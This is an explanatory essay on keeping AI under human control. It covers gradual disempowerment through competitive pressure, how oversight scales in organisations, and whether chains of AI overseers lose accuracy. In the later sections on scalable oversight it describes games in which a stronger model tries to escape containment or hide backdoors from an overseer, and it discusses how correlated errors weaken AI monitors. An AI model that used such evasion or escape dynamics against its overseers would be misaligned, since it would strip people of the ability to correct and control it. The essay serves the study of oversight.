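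| Rivals that have dropped the review | Profit if the firm keeps it (millions) | Profit if the firm drops it (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |

A firm earns 2 million dollars more by dropping the review, whatever its rivals do. Once all ten have dropped it, each earns 3 million instead of 10 million. All of them would like to go back, but the first firm to restore its review would cut its own profit to 1 million.

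An auditor who examined the firms one at a time would find agents that follow instructions and owners who make the best choice open to them. A reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* objected that "corrigible" AI would solve the problem. These agents are already corrigible in the ordinary sense that people can correct them, but their owners lose money by doing so.

Whether firms keep their reviews depends on how many firms there are. Dropping a review saves a firm 3 million dollars but causes 10 million in damage, which all the firms share equally. With two firms, each would bear 5 million of the damage from dropping its own review, so both would keep it without any agreement. With three, each would bear 3.3 million and still keep it. With four, the share falls to 2.5 million, less than the saving, so each firm would drop its review. The agents and the review are the same in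 every case, so checking any single firm would not reveal the difference.

Duvenaud describes the same pattern in online video. Viewers regret watching clickbait, and producers know they are making it, but producers of better videos get fewer views. Giving every producer an obedient AI system would not change the incentive to make clickbait.

Overseeing each system and steering the whole are therefore different tasks, although progress on one can help with the other. If AI overseers could do the engineers' review equally well for less than 1 million dollars, every firm would keep the review. A fine could also work if it cost a firm that skipped the review more than 2 million dollars on average. But somebody would have to detect the offence and impose the fine, and the firms might use their influence to prevent that.

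### Ownership, law and resistance

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but remains far from convinced. He asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He points out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies hardly ever unite that way except against extreme criminals. He also sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humanity, least of all Chinese systems with American ones. He expects many people to own AI, with plenty of checks and balances.

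Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't require collusion. He also doubts that owners will stay in charge of their systems, because those who let AI act on its own will outcompete those who insist on approving its decisions. The example of the ten firms supports his point about collusion, since their reviews disappear because nobody coordinates. Dispersed ownership protects people against a conspiracy but can make it harder for them to agree on restraint. Cowen's point about control is stronger, because if people have never steered civilisation as a whole, AI can't take that ability from them. It could still remove the conditions that made steering less necessary.

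Davidson thinks people would keep their economic power by owning capital. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to human owners, who can use AI to invest it. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, answered that property and taxation both depend on the state, and that people would have to rely on it more than they do now. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. A defender of the paper replied that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while someone who lives only on capital may have no way to recover. That difference would make people vulnerable, but it doesn't show that anyone would take their property. Duvenaud himself says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small share of the income for ever.

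The two sides also disagree about whether people with formal power will keep real power. Kulveit notes that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say over it. He expects AI systems in government to serve the institution, with the people nominally in charge approving the systems' recommendations. One participant in the exchange objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, rebels overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. This is a good objection, because the British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it but is poor evidence that rulers lose power without noticing.

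*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on holding AI agents liable, relies on politics for protection. It points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that people will have these rights, but they doubt the rights will keep working once governments no longer need the people who exercise them.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power, but he expects a small number of capital owners, executives and officials to end up with it. He guesses that a scenario in which AI is technically aligned but everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If power were concentrated, the few who held it could still correct the system, but everyone else would have about as little control as if everyone had lost power.

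In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour about a bank can start a run on it, so they may organise against AI long before they lose the power to do so. This seems the most important omission in the original argument, because societies corrected many earlier harms through protest and regulation. But Jedlička doesn't predict a smooth correction, and he thinks the fear of advanced AI could itself cause major upheaval. Duvenaud also expects conflict, and thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual weakening that makes a coup, or some other sudden loss of power, easier.

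### Advisers who tell the truth

If everyone had an honest and very capable AI adviser, people might see the danger in time. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep competing until they lost power if their own advisers were warning them against it. Duvenaud calls such advisers "the biggest reason for hope".

In the ten-firm market, an honest adviser would tell each owner that everybody will end up worse off, but also that dropping the review pays 2 million dollars whatever the others do. Davidson answers that cooperation is possible because the same parties meet repeatedly. Suppose the ten owners agree to keep the review as long as everybody does, and to drop it for good if anyone cheats. An owner who cheats gains 2 million dollars in the first year and loses 7 million in every year after that. An owner would therefore keep to the agreement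 if a dollar next year is worth more than about 22 cents today, which is true of almost any business.

Davidson's case is thus strong where a few parties can see what the others are doing. It is weaker where a firm can hide its conduct, because the firm could keep its review in name only, let its engineers approve everything unread, and collect the extra 2 million every year without setting off the punishment. New firms that never joined the agreement could also undercut the rest. Davidson's reassurance is also hard to reconcile with Cowen's, since Davidson relies on a few parties holding power and Cowen relies on many holding it.

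Duvenaud gives two reasons why good advice might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI systems that are fully on their side, since such systems could organise very effective protests. Davidson, setting out the strongest version of the opposing case, adds that people who profit from reckless AI may come to prefer advisers that play down the long-term risks, and may dismiss the honest ones as biased.

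Researchers have begun to model whether states competing with each other would still provide for their citizens' welfare. Duvenaud describes a 2025 conference talk on how an arms race can take money from the poor, and a reply that presented a model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare. The number of competitors may matter here too, as it does among the firms, but a two-player model can't show what would happen with five or six.

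### What would count against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues accept much of what supporters of better institutions and AI overseers want. They think aligning individual AI systems is necessary but not enough, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They also suggest requiring human oversight of key decisions, but Mowshowitz expects this to fail. A reviewer who can't follow a decision, and who risks being replaced for slowing it down, has little reason to object. Limited capacity makes that problem worse, but the ten firms show that the problem can arise even when the engineers are able to do the job.

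The argument does not require people to approve every decision. Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Duvenaud would accept handing over most decisions if people, on reflection, would approve of how AI was making them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and having no realistic way of getting it back. By that definition, a city that lets AI run its buses has not lost control if it can still change the routes or dismiss the operator.

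The argument would look much weaker if a country came to rely mainly on taxes from AI profits and its government still gave way to voters, over several elections, on matters that cost it money. It would also count against the argument if people repeatedly took decisions back from AI after something went wrong, and accepted the expense. Rising living standards would not count against it, because Duvenaud expects them in the early stages anyway. The argument is therefore hard to test, since a society on its way to disempowerment could look prosperous for decades. A better measure would be how hard it is to take work back from AI, such as how long a tax office would need to return its work to human staff, and whether anyone still knew how to do it.

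## Does the cost of regulation outgrow the system?

Whether better structure removes the limit on oversight or only postpones it depends largely on whether the scaling exponent is above 1. Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Functions from Cells to Society*, estimated exponents for a wider range of systems than anyone else, from bacteria to American cities. They later retitled the study *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*

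The paper counts anything as a regulator if its main role is to moderate, adjust or coordinate how other parts of the system interact. Managers qualify, but factory workers and janitors do not. In a cell, the regulators are regulatory genes, which control when other genes are active so that the cell doesn't make two proteins at the same time if they would interfere with each other. This is only a rough stand-in for oversight, because managers also plan and hire, lawyers draft contracts that nobody ever disputes, and a safety inspector with no staff doesn't count.

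### Why regulators might grow as the square

The model behind the study starts from pairs. Suppose that *f* workers mix freely, and that any two of them have a fixed chance of getting in each other's way, perhaps by doing the same job twice. There are *f*(*f* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of clashes grows roughly as the square of *f*. The organisation can put up with a clash, pay a regulator to prevent it, or separate the two workers by putting them in different compartments, such as departments. If preventing a clash costs less than the clash itself, an organisation without compartments does best to prevent them all, which takes

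*r* = ρ*f*(*f* − 1)/θ

regulators. Here ρ is half the chance that a given pair clashes, and θ is the number of clashes that one regulator can handle.

In Yang and colleagues' example, one in five pairs of workers clashes, and each regulator handles ten clashes and costs half of what a worker brings in. Twenty workers then need about four regulators. Two hundred workers need about 400, whose pay uses up almost everything the workers bring in. The organisation would have reason to stop growing at about 100 workers, because each further recruit adds more to the cost of regulators than to income.

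Dividing an organisation into departments can greatly reduce the number of regulators it needs. Suppose the same organisation puts its workers in departments of 20, and people in different departments never clash. With 2,000 workers, it then needs 380 regulators, compared with about 40,000 if all the workers mixed freely. With 4,000 workers, it needs 760. Near-decomposability offers this saving, but the example leaves out the cost of keeping departments apart. Yang and colleagues include that cost and find that compartments are worth having only above a certain organisation size. Past that size, the freely mixing part of their model organisation stops growing and every additional worker goes into a compartment, so the number of regulators grows at most in proportion to the organisation's size.

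The scaling exponent should therefore be near 2 for a well-mixed system and near 1 for a compartmented one. Values in between suggest partial compartmenting, and values below 1 suggest that the need for regulators is levelling off or that regulation becomes more efficient with size. Since this covers almost any exponent, a single measurement hardly tests the model. Ranking the exponents of different systems is a better test, because the ranking can be predicted before measuring anything. The genes in a bacterium clearly mix more freely than the staff of a university, so the bacterium should have the higher exponent.

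### The exponents

Yang and colleagues estimated these exponents from existing records. The federal agencies, for example, range from commissions with two employees to the Department of Veterans Affairs, with 391,187. The last column shows the growth in regulators that each exponent implies for a hundredfold growth in size.

| System | Regulators | Exponent (95% interval) | Systems in sample | Growth in regulators |
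|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Regulatory genes | 1.84 (1.75–1.95) | 64 | 4,786-fold |
| US cities | Lawyers | 1.28 (1.24–1.31) | 422 | 363-fold |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | Regulatory genes | 1.28 (1.18–1.38) | 9 | 363-fold |
| US federal agencies | Managers | 0.94 (0.90–0.96) | 121 | 76-fold |
| Norwegian companies | Managers | 0.91 (0.88–0.93) | 802 | 66-fold |
| US universities | Managers | 0.85 (0.83–0.88) | 1,344 | 50-fold |
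| Wikipedia articles | Administrators | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | 6.4 million | 36-fold |
| South Korean companies | Managers | 0.72 (0.70–0.78) | 2,759 | 28-fold |

The order of the scaling exponents fits the model well. Bacteria have few internal walls, so almost any protein can meet any other, and their exponent is near 2. City-dwellers can in principle deal with anyone but mostly deal with people they know, and the exponent for their lawyers is between 1 and 2. Every organisation with departments has an exponent below 1. In a city with a workforce 100 times larger, lawyers' share of workers is 3.6 times as large, while in a Norwegian company 100 times larger, managers' share is about a third smaller.

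The biological rows are less certain than their intervals suggest. The revised study splits the bacteria by size and finds 1.65 for small ones and 1.37 for large ones, which would make sense if large bacteria are partly divided into compartments. Its estimate for eukaryotes, whose cells do have internal compartments, is 0.94, based on 11 species instead of 9, and has changed too much between versions to be strong evidence.

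### Variety of work

Organisations of the same size differ in how many managers they have, and Yang and colleagues tested whether the variety of work explains some of the difference. They measured variety by the entropy of the mix of occupations, which is highest when staff are spread evenly over all the occupations present. They then compared it with how many more or fewer managers there were than size alone predicted. More diverse workforces tended to have more managers for their size. The correlation was 0.59 across industries and 0.20 across federal agencies, so diversity accounts for about 35% of the remaining variation among industries but only 4% among agencies. Yang and colleagues had no occupational data for single companies, so the first correlation is for whole industries.

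This at least weakly supports Ashby's view that variety causes more difficulty than size. In *Scaling laws for function diversity and specialization*, Yang, Holehouse and colleagues (2026) measured variety by counting distinct occupations. They found that the count grows in proportion to the number of staff raised to the power of 0.46 in Norwegian companies and 0.50 in federal agencies. An agency with 100 times the staff of another therefore has about ten times as many occupations.

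Ten times as many occupations make about 100 times as many pairs of occupations. If managers mainly coordinate different kinds of work rather than individual people, the need for them should grow with the number of pairs, which is roughly proportional to staff. Doubling the exponents for occupations gives 0.92 for the companies and 1.00 for the agencies, close to the 0.91 and 0.94 measured for managers, though the match may be a coincidence. The explanation certainly fails for cities, where the number of occupations grows only with the logarithm of the workforce, far too slowly to account for the growth in lawyers.

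### Who does the regulating

On Wikipedia, some forms of regulation grow faster than the number of contributors to an article, and others grow more slowly. Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs*, compared articles by the number of people who had ever edited them. The activity of administrators, who can restrict editing and settle disputes, grew as the number of contributors raised to the power of about 0.9. For bots, the programs that enforce simple rules, the exponent was about 0.7. It was about 1.3 for both the length of discussions and the number of reverts, in which one contributor undoes another's edit. Edits themselves grew in proportion to contributors. If the trend held, contributors would undo a third of all edits on an article with 16,500 contributors, and every edit on one with about 640,000.

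Administrators keep up partly because contributors form clusters. An article with 100 times as many people in its network of interactions has only about 24 times as many clusters, and the number of administrators and bots grows almost in proportion to the number of clusters. Contributors also try to settle disputes among themselves first, and the norms they agree on can prevent later disputes from reaching an administrator. In Yoon and colleagues' model, without this learning, administrators' work would grow with an exponent of about 1.3, as fast as disputes, even with the clustering they measured. However, they inferred the rate of learning from the exponent it is supposed to explain, so the model shows that learning could slow the growth of administrators' work but not that it does.

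The number of official overseers can thus grow slowly while the total effort of keeping order grows fast, because ordinary members do much of the work. Yang and colleagues suspect something similar in large organisations, which have fewer managers per employee but a reputation for bureaucracy. An employee filling in compliance forms is doing regulatory work that a count of managers leaves out. If such work grows faster than the organisation, total regulatory effort could scale with an exponent above 1 even though the number of managers scales with an exponent of 0.91.

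### Having overseers and having enough of them

In a Norwegian company 100 times larger than another, each manager is responsible for about one and a half times as many people. Perhaps large companies supervise more efficiently, or perhaps they supervise less well. The scaling exponent would be the same either way, so it doesn't show which is true. Nobody yet knows whether the amount of regulation in a system is optimal, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Laws of Regulatory Functions*, the project behind the study.

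Bacteria are the most likely to be near the optimum, since natural selection has had a very long time to remove genes that do more harm than good. It is much less clear that the lesson applies to people. Hyejin Youn, who co-wrote the study, told the Santa Fe Institute that the mechanisms in a cell or an organ might or might not apply to a social system.

The data for human systems are also cross-sectional. They compare large and small organisations at one time and don't follow any of them as it grows, which can give very different results. Large American universities have fewer managers for their size than small ones, yet Yang and colleagues note that regulatory costs at universities have risen over time, and administrative spending reached 122 billion dollars in 2014–15, about as much as universities spent on teaching. A company's management costs may therefore not follow the 0.91 curve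 as it expands.

Survivorship bias probably makes the exponents for companies look too favourable. Suppose half of firms could supervise 10,000 workers cheaply, and the other half would need so many managers that they went bankrupt before reaching that size. A survey of large firms would include only the first half, so the results would show that large firms need few managers. That would be true of the firms surveyed but a poor guide for a small firm that doesn't know which half it belongs to.

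### When growth waited for writing

Historical records can include societies that failed, and they follow the same places over time. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) uses Seshat, a databank that describes past societies century by century. The paper's sample covers 285 political units, from villages to empires, in 30 regions. It runs from the Neolithic to just before the industrial revolution.

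The analysis combined nine characteristics, including population, territory, writing and money, into two scores. The first rises when all nine rise together and accounts for 77% of the variation. The second accounts for only 6% and rises when writing, texts and money increase more than population and territory. As the first score increases, the average of the second falls, then rises, then falls again.

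Shin and colleagues interpret this as three stages. Polities first grow mainly in size, until they reach the Scale Threshold. Record-keeping and exchange then improve faster than size grows, until polities pass the Information Threshold and size again grows faster. Their example is Japan's Kansai region, which crossed the second threshold between about AD 400 and 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a law code, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's, and its dominant clan had greatly expanded the area it controlled.

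If they are right, the capacity argument and the institutional answer each describe part of the process, because rulers without good records ran into a limit and new ways of handling information then raised it. But the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Growing states might have adopted writing because they could now afford scribes, or copied it from neighbours who were also growing for other reasons.

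The Inca also fit badly. By 1500 their empire had just passed the Information Threshold on the first score, but its second score was very low and it used knotted cords, called quipu, instead of writing. Shin and colleagues describe the thresholds as porous, which allows for such cases but makes the thresholds weaker as limits. They also suggest that some societies collapsed because their information processing never caught up with their size. This would be the most useful finding for anyone worried about oversight today, but the data are too sparse to test it.

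Seshat has been controversial. A 2019 study in *Nature* used the databank to argue that large societies came before belief in moralising gods. Retraction Watch reported that the researchers retracted it after critics prompted a reanalysis that weakened the conclusions. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* later corrected the study's errors in coding and handling missing data, and found that the main results hardly changed.

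That dispute was about religious beliefs, which Shin and colleagues' scores do not include. In the published *Reviewers' Comments* on their paper, one reviewer called the data robust. But Shin and colleagues also had to fill gaps in the data with statistical estimates. Societies without writing tend to leave the fewest records, so the gaps may be worst around the first threshold. Miranda and Freeman, in *The two types of society*, find that Seshat's societies largely fall into two broad groups, but Shin and colleagues think a similar clustering in their own scores comes from how the databank samples each region's history.

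Shin and colleagues declined to speculate when a reviewer asked whether the cycle continued into the industrial era, and civilisational scale is even further from their evidence. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, estimates that the largest polity has grown from hundreds of people to billions, with connections inside it multiplying especially fast in the last few decades. There is only one world system, so nobody can compare it with others of different sizes to fit an exponent. Nor is there a competitor to replace it if it regulates itself badly, as there may be for a company. Faster connections may also be moving it towards the well-mixed end of the range, where regulation costs most.

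### Whether AI agents mix freely

Suppose a firm has ten overseers for 100 AI agents and expands to 10,000 agents. If overseers multiply as managers do in Norwegian companies, it will need about 660. If they multiply as lawyers do in American cities, it will need 3,630. At the bacterial exponent of 1.84, it would need about 48,000, nearly five for every agent.

Small teams of agents have so far seemed more like the bacteria. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that in tests of 260 combinations of model, task and team layout, the number of reasoning turns grew roughly as team size to the power 1.72. On that trend, a team of ten would take about 157 turns, while a single agent would take about seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed, partly because of coordination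 overhead.

The figure of 1.72 measures the agents' own effort, and the number of overseers might grow differently. It also pools several layouts and comes from small teams, so the figure for ten agents is an extrapolation. Layout made a large difference even among three agents, which took about 11 turns when they worked separately and 26 when they all talked to one another. Teams with one agent in charge took about 28 turns, although errors caused less extra work than in the teams without a leader. Yang and colleagues' model would predict that a leader saves no turns here, because compartments and their heads are not worth adding in a very small group.

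Evidence on larger populations comes from two studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds clearly stronger communities than in a randomly rewired network with the same number of links per agent. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds weak communities, with an average of only 3.44 steps between any two agents. These findings can both be right, because a network can be more divided than a random one and still have few barriers between its communities.

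In the second study, Moltbook has a modularity of 0.352, on a scale where higher values mean more separate communities. Yoon and colleagues found an average of 0.79 for interactions among Wikipedia editors, where administrators do benefit from the clustering. Scores from different networks aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Moltbook's agents mix more freely than Wikipedia's editors. Moltbook also depends on hubs, with a tenth of the agents receiving nearly half of all interactions. An overseer could learn a lot by watching those agents, but a mistake by one of them could reach many communities at once.

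People separate into groups partly because nobody has time to deal with everyone. Yang and colleagues cite telephone records in which total contacts grow with city size at an exponent of about 1.2, far below the 2 expected if everyone contacted everyone else. An AI agent can handle many more contacts than a person, so any such limit must come from its computing budget or from the people who set it up. Moltbook's links grow with its membership much as they do in human networks, which suggests that some limit already applies there. But its agents mostly converse, and agents that share a firm's codebase may affect one another far more.

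Compartments for agents should at least be easy to create. A cell has to build membranes, and a company has to appoint a head of department, but an engineer can restrict an agent's access by changing a few settings. The main drawback is that the firm loses flexibility. Bacteria can add a new gene and its regulation without reorganising anything else, and Yang and colleagues see the same advantage in start-ups, where everybody works with everybody. A firm that lets any agent use any tool or file has that advantage too, and may be reluctant to give it up until the clashes become expensive.

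Yang and colleagues judged how modular their systems were from general descriptions and did not measure it. A firm could measure this for its own agents by mapping which ones use each other's work, and repeating this as their number grows. The map would have to include shared files and memories as well as messages.

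## Do chains of overseers lose accuracy?

In a government, inspectors act on instructions that a department head passes down from a minister. In nested oversight, people check an AI system they can understand, that system checks a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to the strongest. Both arrangements spread the work, but if every link loses some accuracy, a long chain may lose most of it. Economists studied this problem in firms long before AI researchers did.

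### A firm with a billion workers

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. He thought some loss was inevitable even among willing staff, and cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which a story or drawing was passed from person to person. In one, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl in turn, each working from the previous person's copy, and the series ended with a recognisable cat. Bartlett's subjects often believed they had left out nothing important.

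Suppose each manager has *s* subordinates and each link preserves a share *a* of the intention. A firm with *N* workers then needs log *N* / log *s* links between the owner and the workers, and the share that reaches the workers is

*a*^(log *N* / log *s*).

If each manager has ten subordinates, a firm with a billion workers, roughly one in eight people on Earth, needs nine links between the owner and the lowest level. If each link preserves 95% of the owner's intention, about 63% (0.95^9) remains after nine links, which is a mild loss for a firm of that size. If each link preserves only 80%, about 13% remains.

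The firm could give each manager five subordinates instead of ten, so that each subordinate is supervised more closely. It would then need about thirteen links, and each link would have to preserve about 96.5% just to match the earlier result.

Williamson modelled how large a firm should grow if some of the owner's intentions are lost at each link in the chain of command, which is called control loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker who carries out those intentions perfectly brings in twice the worker's wage, that managers earn 30% more than the people directly below them, and that each manager has ten subordinates. The most profitable size is then about 100 workers if each link preserves 80% of the owner's intentions, 65,000 if it preserves 90%, and 23 billion if it preserves 95%. Whether control loss limits real organisations therefore depends on differences of a few percentage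 points in how well intentions are preserved, which is hard to measure.

### Random checks, second messengers and specialists

In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a 2009 review of the economic theory, Mookherjee points out that Williamson assumed the loss at each link without explaining it. In 1978 Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz tried to derive it from incentives. In their model, supervisors check subordinates at random and dock the pay of anyone they catch shirking, and the owner checks the top supervisors in the same way. If these checks keep everybody working 90% of the time, the workers deliver 90% of their possible output whether the firm has two layers or ten. The loss doesn't accumulate because a supervisor who shirks does harm only by letting workers shirk more, and the supervisor above prevents that.

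Their result depends on workers not knowing when they are being watched. If they know, they work only at those times, and the firm needs as much supervision time as working time at every layer, so the owner soon runs out of hours.

Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) combined the two approaches. In his model, a firm's output depends on the efforts of all its layers multiplied together, so ten layers at 90% effort would deliver only 35% of full output. Reviewers disagree about what this implies for firm size. Mookherjee reads the model as limiting size when nobody can work at full effort, while Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, read it as showing that profit keeps rising with size. Mookherjee also objects that Qian doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on subordinates.

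A chain of overseers can lose accuracy when its middle layers interpret instructions. In a ministry, for example, these layers turn a phrase such as "adequate human supervision" into rules that an inspector can apply, and a misreading at one layer passes to every layer below, however hard people work. Random checks can keep everyone diligent without correcting the misreading. Calvo and Wellisz's answer therefore works well for the loss of effort, but less well for the loss of meaning that Bartlett observed.

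van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, side with Williamson and go further. Using a simulation, they argue that control eventually collapses in every organisation, even in a stable environment, once superiors have too little information to diagnose what is wrong. They also reject a 1980 model by Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller in which monitoring stops errors from accumulating, on the ground that a copy can't be more faithful than its original.

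That is true of a single line of copies, but an organisation can send the same message by several routes. Suppose three people independently relay a yes-or-no instruction at every link, each with 95% accuracy, and the next layer follows the majority. Each link is then right 99.3% of the time, and all nine links in a chain are right about 94% of the time, compared with 63% for single messengers. The owner can also skip the chain and examine a random sample of the workers' output. Mookherjee describes a similar idea from Samta Datta, in whose model firms judge supervisors by checking their subordinates' work. Under plausible conditions, these firms could also grow without limit.

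Both remedies fail if the people involved collude to hide something. Jean Tirole showed in 1986 that a worker may gain by bribing a supervisor to suppress evidence, and that preventing this costs the owner money or weakens the worker's incentives. Masatoshi Tsumagari proposed giving supervisors overlapping responsibilities, so that each one's report checks a neighbour's. A firm can then grow wider without adding layers, and in his model collusion doesn't limit its size.

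Specialisation reduces the loss because most problems pass through fewer links. In the "knowledge hierarchies" that Goubko and Mishin mention among other approaches, workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest upwards. If every layer solves 90% of the problems that reach it, more than 99% of problems arrive undistorted at somebody who can solve them, even if each link garbles 5% of those it carries. But the rarest problems, one in a billion, pass through all nine links to the top and have only a 63% chance of arriving intact. These may be the problems the head of the organisation most needs to understand.

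### How many steps to take

In Williamson's model, the loss at each link stays the same, so extra links always increase the total loss. A chain of AI overseers may behave differently, because adding a link narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the system it oversees, which should make every link more reliable.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out when this benefit outweighs the cost. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually stronger system that tries to escape its control. They borrow Elo ratings from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

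1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins about one game in eleven if it is 400 points behind, and it has to be about 800 points ahead to win 99 games in 100.

These ratings measure a model's skill at a particular oversight game, with a separate rating for each of the two roles. Engels and colleagues compared them with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play it, then rise in a straight line, then level off once further ability no longer helps. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

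To design a chain, Engels and colleagues divide the gap in general ability into *n* equal steps. A win at one step supplies the trusted overseer for the next. The chain succeeds only if every overseer wins, so they multiply the probabilities of winning each step, then choose the *n* from 1 to 20 that gives the highest result. The table applies their formula to a gap of 800 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Its columns differ in how far the game favours the overseer when the two sides are equally able.

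| Steps in the chain | Game favours neither side | Favours the overseer by 400 points | Favours the overseer by 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

A chain of overseers can therefore help a great deal, but only if checking is easier than evading the check. Otherwise, a single step is best, because the chances of success at each step multiply and every extra step adds another contest that favours the evader. Even when checking is easier, a chain can have too many steps.

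Engels and colleagues then measured how real models performed in four games and used the results to predict the success of the best chain across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hidden opponent in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Flag a program that contains hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
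| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, while players acting at random in the other games would almost never win. More encouragingly for debate, judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters did not become more persuasive as theirs did. In Mafia and Wargames, overseers also gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more, mainly because more capable models were more likely to write a program that worked.

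All these success rates are far below the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite an American target of keeping the yearly chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core below one in 10,000. They also note that a company would have to repeat the process as it built new systems. If each new generation carried a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half by the seventh.

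Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated their predictions for chains from the results, so they didn't test whether a win at one step provides a trustworthy overseer for the next. This is probably the largest gap in the predictions, because catching one planted fault in a system is very different from making the system safe to rely on. They also told models to act against the overseer rather than training them to, and they acknowledge that role-playing an escape differs from carrying one out. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than current systems. The figures are best read as showing that success can be measured and can vary widely between tasks.

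Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the links succeed or fail independently. If nine links each work 95% of the time and always fail together, the whole chain works 95% of the time instead of 63%. Shared weaknesses can make a chain more reliable on average, but when it fails, later links are unlikely to catch the error.

### Weak judges of strong models

More recent experiments have examined single links more closely. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. It reports that when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, both human and AI judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that debate also helps a weak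 judge decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward in training.

Human and AI judges may not benefit equally from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. People also did better on related topics afterwards (58.4% compared with 50.6%), but this second gain was not statistically significant.

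The AI judges began with much higher accuracy and responded differently to debate. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. The title's conclusion about weaker models is therefore too sweeping. Still, a company can't assume that a procedure that helps one judge will help its replacement, so it would have to retest each link whenever it changed the model. The human result is also less reassuring than the size of the improvement suggests, because a first link that is right 58% of the time gives later links little reliable information.

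### Overseers that miss the same things

The three messengers in the example above made their mistakes independently, and companies that use several AI reviewers rely on similar independence. If three reviewers each independently miss 10% of failures, all three miss the same failure only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three identical reviewers would still miss 10%, because the second and third would catch nothing that the first missed.

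Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how several hundred models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design.

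*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, AI overseers will become less independent as people rely on them more.

Shared errors also make a single link in the chain less accurate. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It marked stronger models down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The second error is a problem for nested oversight, where every judge is weaker than the system it judges.

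Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by twenty firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank them, around 20% got none. An applicant underrated by one firm's model may be underrated by the other firms' models too.

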